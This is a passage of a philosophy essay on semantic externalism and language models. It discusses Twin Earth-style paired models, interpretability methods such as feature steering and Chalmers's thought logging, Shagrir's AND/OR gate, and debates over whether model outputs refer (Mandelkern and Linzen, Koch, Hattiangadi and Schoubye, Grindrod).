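Researchers can also change a feature and check whether the output changes as its label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did this with a feature in a small Qwen model that had been labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the passages that activated it most. The model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. If the label were a good guide to what the feature does, strengthening the feature should have produced more of them, but at the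 highest setting there were none. At half that setting, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

None of these tests can distinguish water from XYZ, because the paired models would give the same results on all of them. Suppose the researcher on Earth receives a copy of Twin Earth's model, finds the familiar direction and labels it "water". If what a direction represents depends on where the model's training texts came from, her label is wrong, and she could discover this only by tracing the texts. If her label is as correct for this model as for her own, the difference between the planets lies in the researchers' words, not in the models' states. The conceptual reading doesn't settle which is the case, because it concerns only what follows if a label is true.

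### Logging a system's beliefs

Chalmers thinks interpreters should do more than label features. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts wouldn't show which. It also matters whether the system has a proposition as a goal or only believes it. So he proposes that interpreters attribute propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that something is the case. His long-term aim is a "thought logging" program that would record a system's most important attitudes over time. If the system were playing chess, the log might record that it had the goal of winning and gave a probability of 0.8 to winning if it made a certain queen move.

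The proposal adapts a project that David Lewis described in 1974. Lewis imagined starting with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and working out what Karl believed, desired and meant. Chalmers would start with computational facts, such as a network's weights, activations and history, and any relevant facts about its environment. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he also allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal.

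Researchers can check whether such an attribution is correct, as they can with feature labels. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located activations in the model GPT-J that seemed to carry the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers can alter such a model so that it places the tower in Rome and advises people to fly there to see it. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", the altered model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the proposition. It would be an exaggeration to say without qualification that the altered model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

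A thought logger with access only to weights and activations would produce the same log for both of the paired models. If externalism applies to these models, an entry such as "Judges that water is wet" would be true of Earth's model and false of the other.

The first solution Chalmers offers is to also give the thought logger facts about the environment. For the paired models, that would mean including which planet the archive came from. He cautions that we may not know in advance how to specify the environment, and that some relevant facts may be unknown.

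Another option is to log only the narrow content that Chalmers thinks every mental state has. He suggests that this may be enough for many interpretability purposes. It is probably enough to predict what a model will print, since the paired models always print the same thing.

He also suggests a compromise, in which the interpreter uses environmental facts where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere. Instead of "water", the log entry might be "the clear liquid around here". This would work well enough for Oscar, but it is harder to say what "here" means for a model that has only received text and may be running in several cities at once. "The liquid that the writers of the training texts called 'water'" would pick out the right liquid on each planet, but that entry would be accurate only if the model represented its own training texts. A model could write competently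 about rivers without doing so.

On McKinsey's criterion, rewriting an entry in this way can turn a wide description into a narrow one without changing the machine. Both descriptions could be true of the same state, so this doesn't show that the wideness was only in the label. The same patch of skin can be both red and sunburnt, though only "sunburnt" implies anything about the sun.

Anyone who retreats to narrow content also has to explain what gives a state that content. Internalists often appeal to the state's role among other states. For example, a state might mean "and" because of the way the system moves between it and its two parts. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which lists Chalmers among the internalists, objects that this kind of structure doesn't settle what a state means, because an electrical panel can have the same logical structure as a system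 that represents something. According to the paper, a state expresses "and" only if the states it connects already express propositions. This is a serious objection to the view that structure alone gives states their content, and it would apply equally to both of the paired models. If that view were right, a thought logger would have no more reason to write "the clear liquid around here" than to describe a circuit with the same structure.

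## Are machine states externally individuated because people assign their meaning?

If a circuit can have the same structure as a system that represents something, structure alone may not give a machine's states any content. One common suggestion is that people provide it. The shape "7" on a calculator's display stands for seven because engineers chose it and users read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something, whether or not anyone intends anything. A state's intentionality is derived if the state is about something only because of people's intentions, interpretations or conventions. Otherwise it is original, and the usual example is human thought.

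If all machine content is derived, no machine state can represent anything unless somebody has given it a meaning. Write Rx for "x is a machine state that represents something" and Ayx for "y is a person outside the machine who helped to give x its meaning". The claim is then

□∀x (Rx → ∃y Ayx).

It follows that every machine state with content, including the calculator's state for seven, depends on something outside the machine. Externalism about machines would again be trivially true, and this time the argument doesn't need Kripke's thesis about origins.

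### Meanings that people assign

The argument from assigned meaning is harder to dismiss than the one about chips and factories. The people who assign a meaning to a display explain why it is about the number seven, whereas Oscar's mother doesn't explain what his thoughts are about. The display's dependence on those people therefore seems to meet Burge's constitutive standard as well as McKinsey's metaphysical one. It also passes the duplicate test, since a green lamp that means "ready" in one factory could have a perfect duplicate that means "stop" in another.

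Even so, an assigned meaning may reveal very little about the machine. Frances Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, describes two physically identical answering machines. One, built for single people, says "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and says "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The messages sound the same, but a linguist would classify them differently because of where the machines are used.

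Egan was replying to Jerry Fodor, who had argued that states belong to different scientific kinds only if they differ in what they can cause. Fodor imagined calling every particle in the universe an "H-particle" while his dime was heads up and a "T-particle" while it was tails up. He could then change the kind of every particle at once by turning over the dime. He thought a physics that used these kinds would be mad, and that a psychology that classified the Twin Earth twins' thoughts by the liquid around them would make the same mistake.

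Egan agrees that the H-particles are useless, because the position of Fodor's dime explains nothing about particles. But Egan thinks distinctions that depend on something outside the things themselves can still help to explain them. For example, geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origins, and biologists would count a new animal exactly like a pterodactyl as a separate species if it had different ancestors.

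Some assigned meanings explain more than others. If I announce that my kettle's "on" light represents Napoleon, nothing about the kettle becomes easier to explain. The meaning of a calculator's display explains why shopkeepers rely on it to do their accounts. But that is an explanation of what people do with the calculator, and an engineer could still describe how each circuit affects the next without mentioning numbers.

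An assigned meaning need not be arbitrary. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), the philosopher Oron Shagrir allows that the contents of a laptop's states may come from its designers or users rather than from whoever is observing it. He reports a related view from Dimitri Coelho Mollo, that whether a laptop is a computer depends on people's minds but is still an objective fact, which an outside observer can't change by looking at the laptop differently.

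The triviality argument also leaves out a difference between kinds of derived content. Suppose that engineers on Earth and Twin Earth build identical machines with two dials, labelled "water level" and "number of turns". People give both dials their meaning. But if Putnam and Burge are right about the engineers' words, the first dial is about H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, while the second is about the same thing on both planets. The first dial's meaning therefore depends both on the people who assigned it and on the liquid that their own thoughts depend on. Only the dependence on people is trivial, because it holds for both dials.

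### A gate that computes AND and OR

Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) argues that a machine alone does not determine even what it computes. His example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, all between 0 and 10 volts. The gate emits a high voltage (5 to 10 volts) if both inputs exceed 5 volts, a low voltage (0 to 2.5 volts) if both are below 2.5 volts, and a medium voltage (2.5 to 5 volts) otherwise. To describe the gate as computing a function of 0s and 1s, we have to decide which voltages count as 1.

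| Inputs (in either order) | Output | If 1 means 5 volts or more | If 1 means 2.5 volts or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the cut-off at 5 volts, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. With the cut-off at 2.5 volts, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The gate behaves the same way in both cases.

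Larger devices have the same ambiguity. Shagrir pairs this gate with another that computes XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1) at the higher cut-off and OR at the lower. At the higher cut-off, the pair adds its inputs, so 1 and 1 produce 10, which is two in binary. At the lower cut-off, both gates compute OR, so the same inputs produce 11.

John Searle once claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it matched the program's structure. Shagrir makes the much more modest claim that some physical systems implement more than one formal structure. Each of his two descriptions groups neighbouring voltages and matches the gate's actual behaviour.

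Shagrir argues that when scientists classify a system by what it computes, they usually consider only the structure it uses for the task. If you and I each use a device to add, our devices are doing the same computation, even if mine could also serve as a pair of OR gates and yours couldn't. The device's physical properties support both structures, so something else must determine which one counts. He concludes that this depends, at least partly, on content. If low and medium voltages both stand for green things and high voltages for red things, the cut-off is at 5 volts and the gate computes AND. If only low voltages stand for green things, it computes OR.

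On this view, most changes of content don't change the computation. The gate would still compute AND if its voltages stood for round and rectangular things instead of green and red ones. The computation depends on which voltages represent the same thing. So if Shagrir is right, the paired models still perform the same computation, because replacing H₂O with XYZ throughout doesn't change which states represent the same thing. Outside facts could help determine what a model computes even if the chemistry of the rivers doesn't.

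### Does anything have to select one function?

Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism* (1980) recommended that psychologists classify mental states without reference to the thinker's surroundings. He held that mental processes are computational. He called computational processes "symbolic" because they operate on representations, and "formal" because they depend only on something like the shape of those representations. On his view, a process runs the same way whether or not its representations are true or refer to anything.

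One of Fodor's examples was a program by Terry Winograd that conversed in English about coloured blocks and carried out instructions to move them. The blocks existed only in a simulation. Fodor compared the program's situation to the one Descartes feared, describing it as a computer dreaming that it was a robot. The program would have run the same way if real blocks had matched its data, so a theory of how it worked didn't need to mention real blocks.

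Shagrir accepts that computers don't respond to meanings. We could reinterpret a pocket calculator's symbols without changing what it does next. But he points out that what a process responds to and how we classify it are separate questions. His gate responds only to voltages, but this doesn't determine whether it computes AND or OR, because both are formal descriptions of the same responses.

The six rows of the table describe a device with three stable levels, and Coelho Mollo argues that this fuller pattern is the device's computational structure. AND and OR are then coarser descriptions that people may find useful for particular purposes, and there is no need to choose between them. This avoids any appeal to content or the environment. Shagrir objects that it makes computational equivalence very rare. If one of two sensors turned out to have an extra stable level that played no part in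 its task, the two would no longer count as performing the same computation. Coelho Mollo accepts this consequence, arguing that the device with more levels can do more.

That seems reasonable for a catalogue of electronic parts, but less satisfactory as an account of computational explanation, because we can explain how two machines add without knowing whether either has a third voltage level.

Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that functional properties, rather than content, determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. In *Computation without Representation* (2008), he holds that functional properties individuate computational states, and that we can specify those properties by explaining the mechanism without mentioning what anything means. The mechanism can include things connected to the computer, such as a keyboard and a display. Suppose the gate controls an arm, which moves when the output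 is high and stays still when it is low or medium. We then have a reason to put the cut-off at 5 volts and say that the gate computes AND.

Shagrir replies that the ambiguity can recur in the arm. A medium output might move it a little and a high output a lot. The gate then computes OR if a small movement counts as moving, and AND if it doesn't. He also describes a device in which the two criteria conflict. Medium and high outputs both represent oranges and low outputs represent apples, but only high outputs move the arm. We would describe the device as computing OR to explain how it sorts fruit, although the movement of the arm suggests AND.

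The first objection shows that the nearest parts of the mechanism aren't always enough to settle what a device computes. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, therefore allow functions that extend further into the environment, still without appealing to content. The second objection assumes that a medium output can represent an orange even though the arm never treats it as one. Someone who thinks that a state's use determines its content could reject that assumption. So Shagrir makes a good case that facts outside a gate can matter to what it computes, but a weaker case that these must be facts about content.

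*Miscomputing Individualistically* argues that causal connections to water can affect the content of our thoughts without affecting the underlying computational structure, a view Fodor would have preferred. Externalism about content doesn't entail externalism about computation, and Shagrir's argument doesn't establish the reverse.

### Burge and Egan on Marr's theory of vision

The dispute over content also concerns Marr's theory of vision, which Burge used to support constitutive dependence. On Egan's reconstruction, Burge starts from the premise that Marr's theory is intentional, meaning that content is part of the theory. He adds that a visual state gets its content from its normal causes, and that different causes could have produced exactly the same physical processes in a person's eyes and nervous system. He concludes that the theory would then have classified the person's states differently.

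Egan rejects the first premise. She thinks that Burge treats everything in Marr's exposition as part of his theory, when some of it only makes the theory easier to understand. Marr describes an early stage of vision by the formula

∇²G ∗ I(x, y),

where I(x, y) is the brightness of the image at each point, G is a bell-shaped function that smooths the image, ∇² measures how sharply the result curves, and ∗ stands for the operation that applies this filter across the image. The places where the value changes sign are the zero-crossings that Burge takes to represent edges in the world. Egan points out that Marr himself said the zero-crossings from individual channels of the visual system were not yet "physically meaningful".

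Marr's theory does rely on facts about the environment. One part uses Shimon Ullman's proof that three views of four non-coplanar points on a rigid object are enough to recover their three-dimensional arrangement. The visual system can exploit this because most things around us are rigid. In a world where most things changed shape as they moved, it would perform the same calculation and often get the shapes wrong. Egan concludes that the environment explains why the calculation is useful but doesn't help determine which calculation it is. Marr's account of the mechanism would still be true of a person moved to such a world.

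She doesn't think psychology always has to ignore the environment. A theory of the mechanisms behind an ability will probably classify states by what is inside the person, while social psychology, which explains how people behave in a particular setting, probably won't. The same division would work for the paired models, since what they refer to affects the truth of their output but not how they produce it.

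I find Egan more convincing about the calculation than about what the theory explains. She acknowledges that a theory of vision has to explain how we recover the shapes of objects, and that an account that mentions only a function on numbers leaves out the shapes. She answers that the theory explains this when combined with assumptions about the environment, and that descriptions of content belong to the combination. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* disagrees, arguing that in some areas of cognitive science content is part of the theory itself. The answer therefore depends largely on where a theory ends and its application begins, and Burge and Egan could disagree about that even if they agreed on every experimental result.

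Egan has since gone further, holding in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, that a mental state could have had different content, or none, and still been the same kind of state. She and Shagrir then argued about a simpler gate, whose output is high when at least one input is high. If high counts as 1, the gate computes OR. If low counts as 1, it computes AND, because the output is low only when both inputs are low. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects the gate to an arm with pressure sensors in two ways. In one, pressure on either side moves the arm, and OR explains the movement. In the other, the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides, and AND explains it. He attributes the difference to what the voltages represent.

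Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* argues that the relevant outside facts are simply causal. On her view, once we specify how the gate responds to each voltage and which voltages the sensors deliver, we know what the arm will do, and saying that a voltage represents pressure doesn't help explain why the arm moves. She is right about the movement, but we still can't determine from a full list of voltages whether to call the gate AND or OR. If Egan says that neither name belongs to the theory, she gives up her own view that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes. If one of them does belong, the wiring around the gate helps decide which, so what the gate computes depends partly on facts outside it.

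### States that nobody programmed

A programmer writing thermostat software can create a variable called "temperature" and decide that it will hold the sensor's reading. The engineers who train a language model make no such decision about its hidden activations. They choose the design, the training text and the error that training reduces, and they decide which string each token number stands for. If they attached the number for "water" to the string "fire" after training, the same arithmetic would produce different sentences. So people assign meanings, or at least spellings, to the model's inputs and outputs. Training adjusts the weights that connect them, and a direction in the hidden activations that responds to passages about rivers may affect the output for months before any researcher finds and labels it.

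If hidden states like this one represent anything, the premise that people assign all machine content looks false as it stands. Nobody assigned the direction a meaning before it was discovered, and the researcher's label can be mistaken, so the label doesn't create the meaning. A defender of the premise could deny that hidden states have content, or say that they get it indirectly from the purposes of the people who built the whole system. Ordinary software differs from this in degree, since compilers also produce intermediate values that no programmer named. But an engineer can trace those values to a program that somebody wrote, and no such program exists for the "water" direction.

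The AND/OR gate problem may be easier to solve inside a trained network than in Shagrir's device. Suppose one unit combines two activations exactly as his gate combines voltages. If later layers react only when its value exceeds 5, it works as an AND gate for them, and if they react to anything above 2.5, it works as an OR gate. If they react differently to all three levels, Coelho Mollo's three-level description seems best. The deciding facts lie outside the unit but inside the model, and researchers can check them because they have the weights. No one needs to have assigned the unit a meaning, and the answer is the same for both of the paired models.

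People's purposes may matter more to what a model says. The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names* argues that the names in ChatGPT's answers refer because its designers intended it to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions. It compares ChatGPT to a thermostat. The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to display the correct temperature, and it does so when it works. The essay borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term "proper function" for what a thing is supposed to do, which can come from evolution or, as here, from a designer.

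The essay opposes Steffen Koch's view that a model inherits the referents of names from the people who wrote its training texts. It claims that training uses the texts only as data about which words are likely to follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. Its evidence includes ChatGPT's account of how it works, which is weak support. The comparison with counting is also doubtful, because a process that operates on word sequences can still produce a system whose use of a name depends on how people used that name.

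Design intentions do explain some cases well. The author shares a first name and an email account with his son, and their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind when a message goes out, but each message is about one of them, because a customer filled in a form and the bank built a system to write to its customers. The author also concludes that a copy of a language model formed by accident, without designers or training texts, would not produce truths, even if it printed the same sentences as ChatGPT.

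If this account is correct, the truth of a model's output depends on a fact about people that might leave no trace in the model. Imagine that one company trains a network to answer questions, and another trains an identical network on the same text only to compress files. On this account, the first network's outputs are true or false, and the second's may not be, even when both print the same sentence. This is a clear case of derived intentionality, but it concerns only what the networks print. To apply it to the content of a particular direction inside them, we would have to add that the designers' purpose extends to states they didn't know about.

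A general intention to produce true answers also doesn't determine whom a name refers to. ChatGPT can answer questions about people its designers have never heard of, and "Samuel was born in Leeds" is neither true nor false until something determines which Samuel it is about. At the bank, the customer's form does this. For ChatGPT, the user's question may sometimes do it, but when the question only repeats a name from history, the obvious candidate is the person earlier writers used the name for. The essay concedes that the meaning of the model's output depends on people having written the training texts intentionally, so the model's designers can't have supplied that meaning alone.

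## Does training on human text make reference too easy?

The people who wrote a model's training texts used names and other words to refer to things around them. If the model's words inherit those connections, they refer to the same things, whether or not anything inside the model is a thought about those things. Several philosophers have used externalist arguments to defend this view of model output. Critics reply that these arguments set the standard for reference so low that almost any machine that handles words would meet it.

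### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from Putnam. Ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts someone the same words. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

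Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the word's natural history, meaning the causal and historical links between a community's use of a word and the thing it refers to. Luke has joined a community whose use of the name "Peano" goes back to Peano, and the ants haven't. What Luke knows about Peano doesn't explain the difference, because he could refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Suppose he had first heard of Peano from a one-sentence article that mistakenly said something about him that is really true of Gödel. That would be the only substantial thing Luke believed about Peano, and he couldn't tell the two men apart, but his word "Peano" would still refer to Peano.

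A common argument against language models is that they receive only strings of symbols, and the form of a string doesn't determine what it is about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings also have histories, and that a word's history can determine what it refers to even if the user knows nothing about the referent. They imagine Izzy, who, like Chalmers's thinkers without senses, has contact with the world only through text. If Izzy learned to write competently, most people would presumably accept that he could write about Peano.

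Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses those words. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they think a chatbot looks much more like Luke than like the ants, because it converses in ordinary ways and can learn ordinary inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner have warned against trivialising membership of a linguistic community. If receiving people's words and putting out more of them were enough, a tape recorder would count as a member.

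### How a model could inherit a name

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, gives a fuller account of what joining a community requires. He starts from Kripke's theory of names, in which parents name a baby, their friends learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker along a chain. Kripke added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has not continued the chain.

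Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and therefore no intentions, so he asks what the intention to match earlier use is for. People mostly use names automatically, without thinking about earlier use. Koch thinks that a name someone has already learned keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently, which a model can't do. But when a speaker first acquires a name, something must connect their future use with other people's past use. In human beings an intention makes this connection, and Koch argues that a language model's design can make it too. Engineers build models to pick up words from texts and use them as the writers did, though they could have built a system that deviated from human usage.

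Koch extends the argument from names to what he calls paradigm terms, a much wider class that includes words for kinds. If he is right, the paired models inherit different referents for "water", because each continues the usage of the writers on its own planet. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names* rejects this view and appeals instead to the designers' intentions.

Koch's argument depends on what it means to apply a word as the texts do. Training rewards a model for predicting where people put the name "Peano". Machines much simpler than a language model can put a name where people put it, and doing so is not obviously the same as using the name to refer to the man they meant.

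### A photocopier and a word counter

A photocopier reproduces words that have long histories, and it does so more reliably than any language model. If reference requires only a history and a mechanism that preserves usage, then the words a photocopier prints refer.

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models' words have no meaning of their own, but they accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. Carson's intentions gave the text its meaning, and the photocopier didn't alter the text. The photocopied words refer because Carson used them to refer, and the photocopier didn't use them at all. By the same reasoning, a photograph of the ants' trail has no more meaning than the trail. This explanation can't simply carry over to language models, because they constantly produce sentences that nobody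 has written.

So does a program that only counts words. An *n*-gram program predicts each word from the few words before it. The simplest useful version, a bigram program, looks at only one:

P(v | u) = (number of times v follows u in the texts) / (number of times any word follows u).

Suppose its texts are "Peano lived in Turin" and "Gödel lived in Princeton". The program picks one of the two names at random, with equal probability, continues with "lived in", and then picks one of the two cities in the same way. One time in four it prints "Peano lived in Princeton", which nobody wrote. The name has the same kind of history as Luke's. If that history is enough for reference, the program has produced a false sentence about Peano.

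Some philosophers would accept this. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine a view they call bibliotechnism, on which language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and not agents. They use *n*-gram programs to show how entirely new text can derive its meaning from the texts the program was built from, and extend the explanation to modern models. If they are right, an account of reference isn't refuted just because an *n*-gram program meets its conditions, but we then learn very little about a model from the fact that its words refer.

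Some models would still fail the standard. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, ask about a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They consider it fairly obvious that such a model would have no philosophical significance, however fluent it was. They intend this as an objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, but an externalist can agree, because nobody used those trails to refer to anything. Suppose that ants, by coincidence, traced an exact copy of the archive that the paired models trained on. A third model trained on that copy in the same way would have the same weights as the other two, but on the externalist view its word "water" would refer to nothing.

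### What a history leaves open

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't generally determine what it refers to. He borrows Peter Lipton's account of explanation, on which we explain why one thing is so rather than another by finding a relevant difference between them. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. But if John has paresis and two people who never had untreated syphilis don't, his untreated syphilis explains why he has it and they don't.

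The history of our word "water" involves H₂O and not XYZ, so it can explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But every water molecule contains oxygen, so whenever people have encountered water, they have encountered oxygen too. The history therefore can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether it would help if chemists used "water" only in the presence of pure samples of H₂O and other speakers deferred to them. But chemists also use the word to ask for a glass of drinking water, which is impure. Michael Weisberg has pointed out that even in the laboratory, what they count as water depends on whether the isotopes matter to the experiment. To defer to the right uses, a speaker would have to distinguish them from the others, an ability that a purely historical account was supposed to make unnecessary.

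This is a good argument against the claim that causal contact alone determines what a word refers to. It is a weaker argument against the claim that a later user of a word can inherit its reference from the people who established it. Luke's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano's beard as surely as to Peano, but Luke doesn't have to rule out the beard, because earlier speakers did that by using the name for a man who taught and wrote books. Similarly, people who drank water and breathed air had given the word "water" a use that excluded oxygen long before any model trained on their texts, so the model only has to continue that use. On Kripke's view, which Ostertag emphasises, continuing a use requires an intention to preserve the reference. Ostertag allows that a model's words could refer if models turned out to have such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them.

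Many words give a model less to inherit. Baggio and Murphy accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for a narrow class of expressions, such as names. But "democracy" doesn't trace back to an object that someone once pointed at, "here" depends on where the speaker is, and "us" depends on whom the speaker means. They also object that models process tokens, which often aren't words. The tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and it is hard to see what history "lessness" could have. This objection seems weaker than the one about "here", because Luke's phone sends the name "Peano" as numbers that stand for letters, and the individual letters have no history that leads to Peano either.

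Names shared by many people are a harder problem. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name in an AI system's output can refer to whatever was the dominant source of the information linked to that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a famous boxer might be the dominant source for "Muhammad". A bank's chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would then be talking about the boxer.

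They add that a model has only one vector for the name, and encodes "bat" the same way whether the word means an animal or sports equipment. That is true of the vector each token starts with, but after several layers of attention the vectors for "Muhammad" in a boxing report and in a letter from a bank can differ. A language model can therefore distinguish uses of a name that a bigram program often can't, but it doesn't follow that the model means one man rather than the other.

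### Does a word need an intention behind it?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only an intention could settle which man a speaker means. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is. They expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners naturally take her to be saying something true. If so, what she said depends on her intention and not on the most reasonable interpretation.

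They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words. Any string of letters could belong to many possible languages, and they argue that only a speaker's intentions and beliefs can connect it to the conventions of one language. On this view, if language models have no intentions or beliefs, their outputs mean nothing.

They require only modest attitudes. Sita's concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, has to explain why she says "bat", but she doesn't have to think about conventions. Mandelkern and Linzen make similar allowances. They reject the requirement that a speaker intend to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, because Luke's word refers to Peano although his belief fits Gödel. They find it more plausible to require only that she implicitly intend to go along with her community's use of the word, since even children meet this requirement. They leave open whether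 a language model could.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are sure that training on human text couldn't give a model reference. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, and engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, so they see nothing in the training that marks the data as language. But what training rewards doesn't settle what the trained network contains. Suppose a direction in the network is active on passages about flying mammals and helps produce the word "bat". This resembles the pattern they say constitutes Sita's intention, except that they would deny the direction is a concept of bats. Their argument therefore depends on the view that a model's internal states can't be about anything except tokens.

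Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples makes the intention requirement look less strict. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, without learning which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the first speaker's intention determines what her report means, and that she may not know its content. They regard such cases as rare, and Sita is still deferring to the other speaker. But they allow that a person can utter a word with a definite meaning without settling that meaning herself. A model that relied on its sources in this way would not need a separate intention for every ambiguous word, though it would still need some way of deferring.

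On their view, the apparent meaning of a model's output is "ersatz". Readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text and choose an interpretation that is likely to teach them something. Baggio and Murphy see a danger in applying this view to names. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography refers to nobody, the biography's claims are true or false only under some reader's interpretation. This seems wrong about ordinary fact-checking, where people look for errors that were in the text before anyone read it.

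Baggio and Murphy's own account has trouble with the same point. Following P. F. Strawson, they hold that people, not words, refer to things. They say that Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and that the difference is in the reader's internal states. But a reader who mistook the trail for a message could be in the same state as one who had received a real message, and would still be wrong about how the marks came to be there.

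Baggio and Murphy also give a linguistic argument against externalism. If John and James are chasing each other, we might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Both sentences seem to describe the same event, but no event can be both skilful and unskilful. Baggio and Murphy conclude that such sentences reflect how people think rather than the structure of the world. They may be right about adverbs, but the argument gives little reason to doubt that the name "John" refers to John.

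### Meaning without a mind behind it

Grindrod takes a position between these two sides. He doubts that a model trained only to predict words has mental states about the world, but he argues that its sentences can still be meaningful. Theories of how thoughts get their content differ from theories of how words get theirs. Even if a community needs intentions to establish a convention, people or systems that later follow it may not need them.

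Grindrod adapts one account from Gareth Evans, who held that producers and consumers together keep a name in use. Producers deal directly with the named person or thing and add to the information that goes with the name. Consumers only draw on that information, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They can state, rephrase and expand on the information that goes with a name. They can also often tell that the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" belong to a person, a place and an organisation.

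Evans thought that a speaker must show an intention to take part in a particular practice, partly because several people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs something else to determine which Barbara a sentence is about. He mentions one possibility from Eliot Michaelson, that how a conversation continues can help settle what a name in it referred to.

His other account comes from Millikan, who thinks that words survive because speakers and hearers both benefit from the responses that words produce. On Grindrod's reading, a word is meaningful on a given occasion if this benefit helps to explain why it appeared. The benefit doesn't explain the shapes the ants made, which were a coincidence. Grindrod argues that it does explain a language model's words, because training has captured many of the factors that led people to use them, whereas a bigram program captures hardly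 any.

This distinction is useful but not sharp. The bigram program prints "lived" after "Peano" because somebody found it useful to write down where Peano lived. The benefit of the words therefore helps explain even this program's output, and a photocopier's too. These machines must differ from a language model in how that benefit explains the output, and Grindrod acknowledges that this also differs between models and people.

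Pepp's *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* divides meaning in a similar way. Words can get meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, or from the language itself, independently of what its users think. She holds that human language has both kinds of meaning and that a model's output has only the second. If she is right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have identified something that model output lacks, but the output still has meaning.

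### What the photocopier lacks

By combining these proposals, we can state conditions under which a system uses a word to refer and doesn't merely copy a word that refers:

1. People used the word for a certain thing, and the system's use of the word descends from theirs.
2. An intention, a training process or something else keeps the system's use in line with theirs.
3. The system can use the word in new sentences, guided by the context and by information associated with the word, and can draw some of the inferences that speakers ordinarily draw from it.

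The third condition can't require that the information be extensive or true, because Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it is false. He can still ask when Peano lived, deny that Peano was a fool, and infer from the sentence that somebody proved something about arithmetic.

| | Descends from people's use | Keeps to that use | Uses the word flexibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants in the sand | No | No | No |
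| Photocopier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bigram program | Yes | Only from one word to the next | New sentences, but almost no sensitivity to context |
| Model trained on the ants' archive | No | There is no use to keep to | Yes |
| Model trained on human text | Yes | Yes, if Koch is right | Yes, for many words |
| Luke | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third condition excludes the photocopier, and the first excludes the model trained on the ants' archive. Neither would be enough by itself. The third is a matter of degree, so there may be no exact point at which a word counter begins to refer as its memory grows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would also require an intention, and a language model would then meet the conditions only if some of its internal states counted as intentions.

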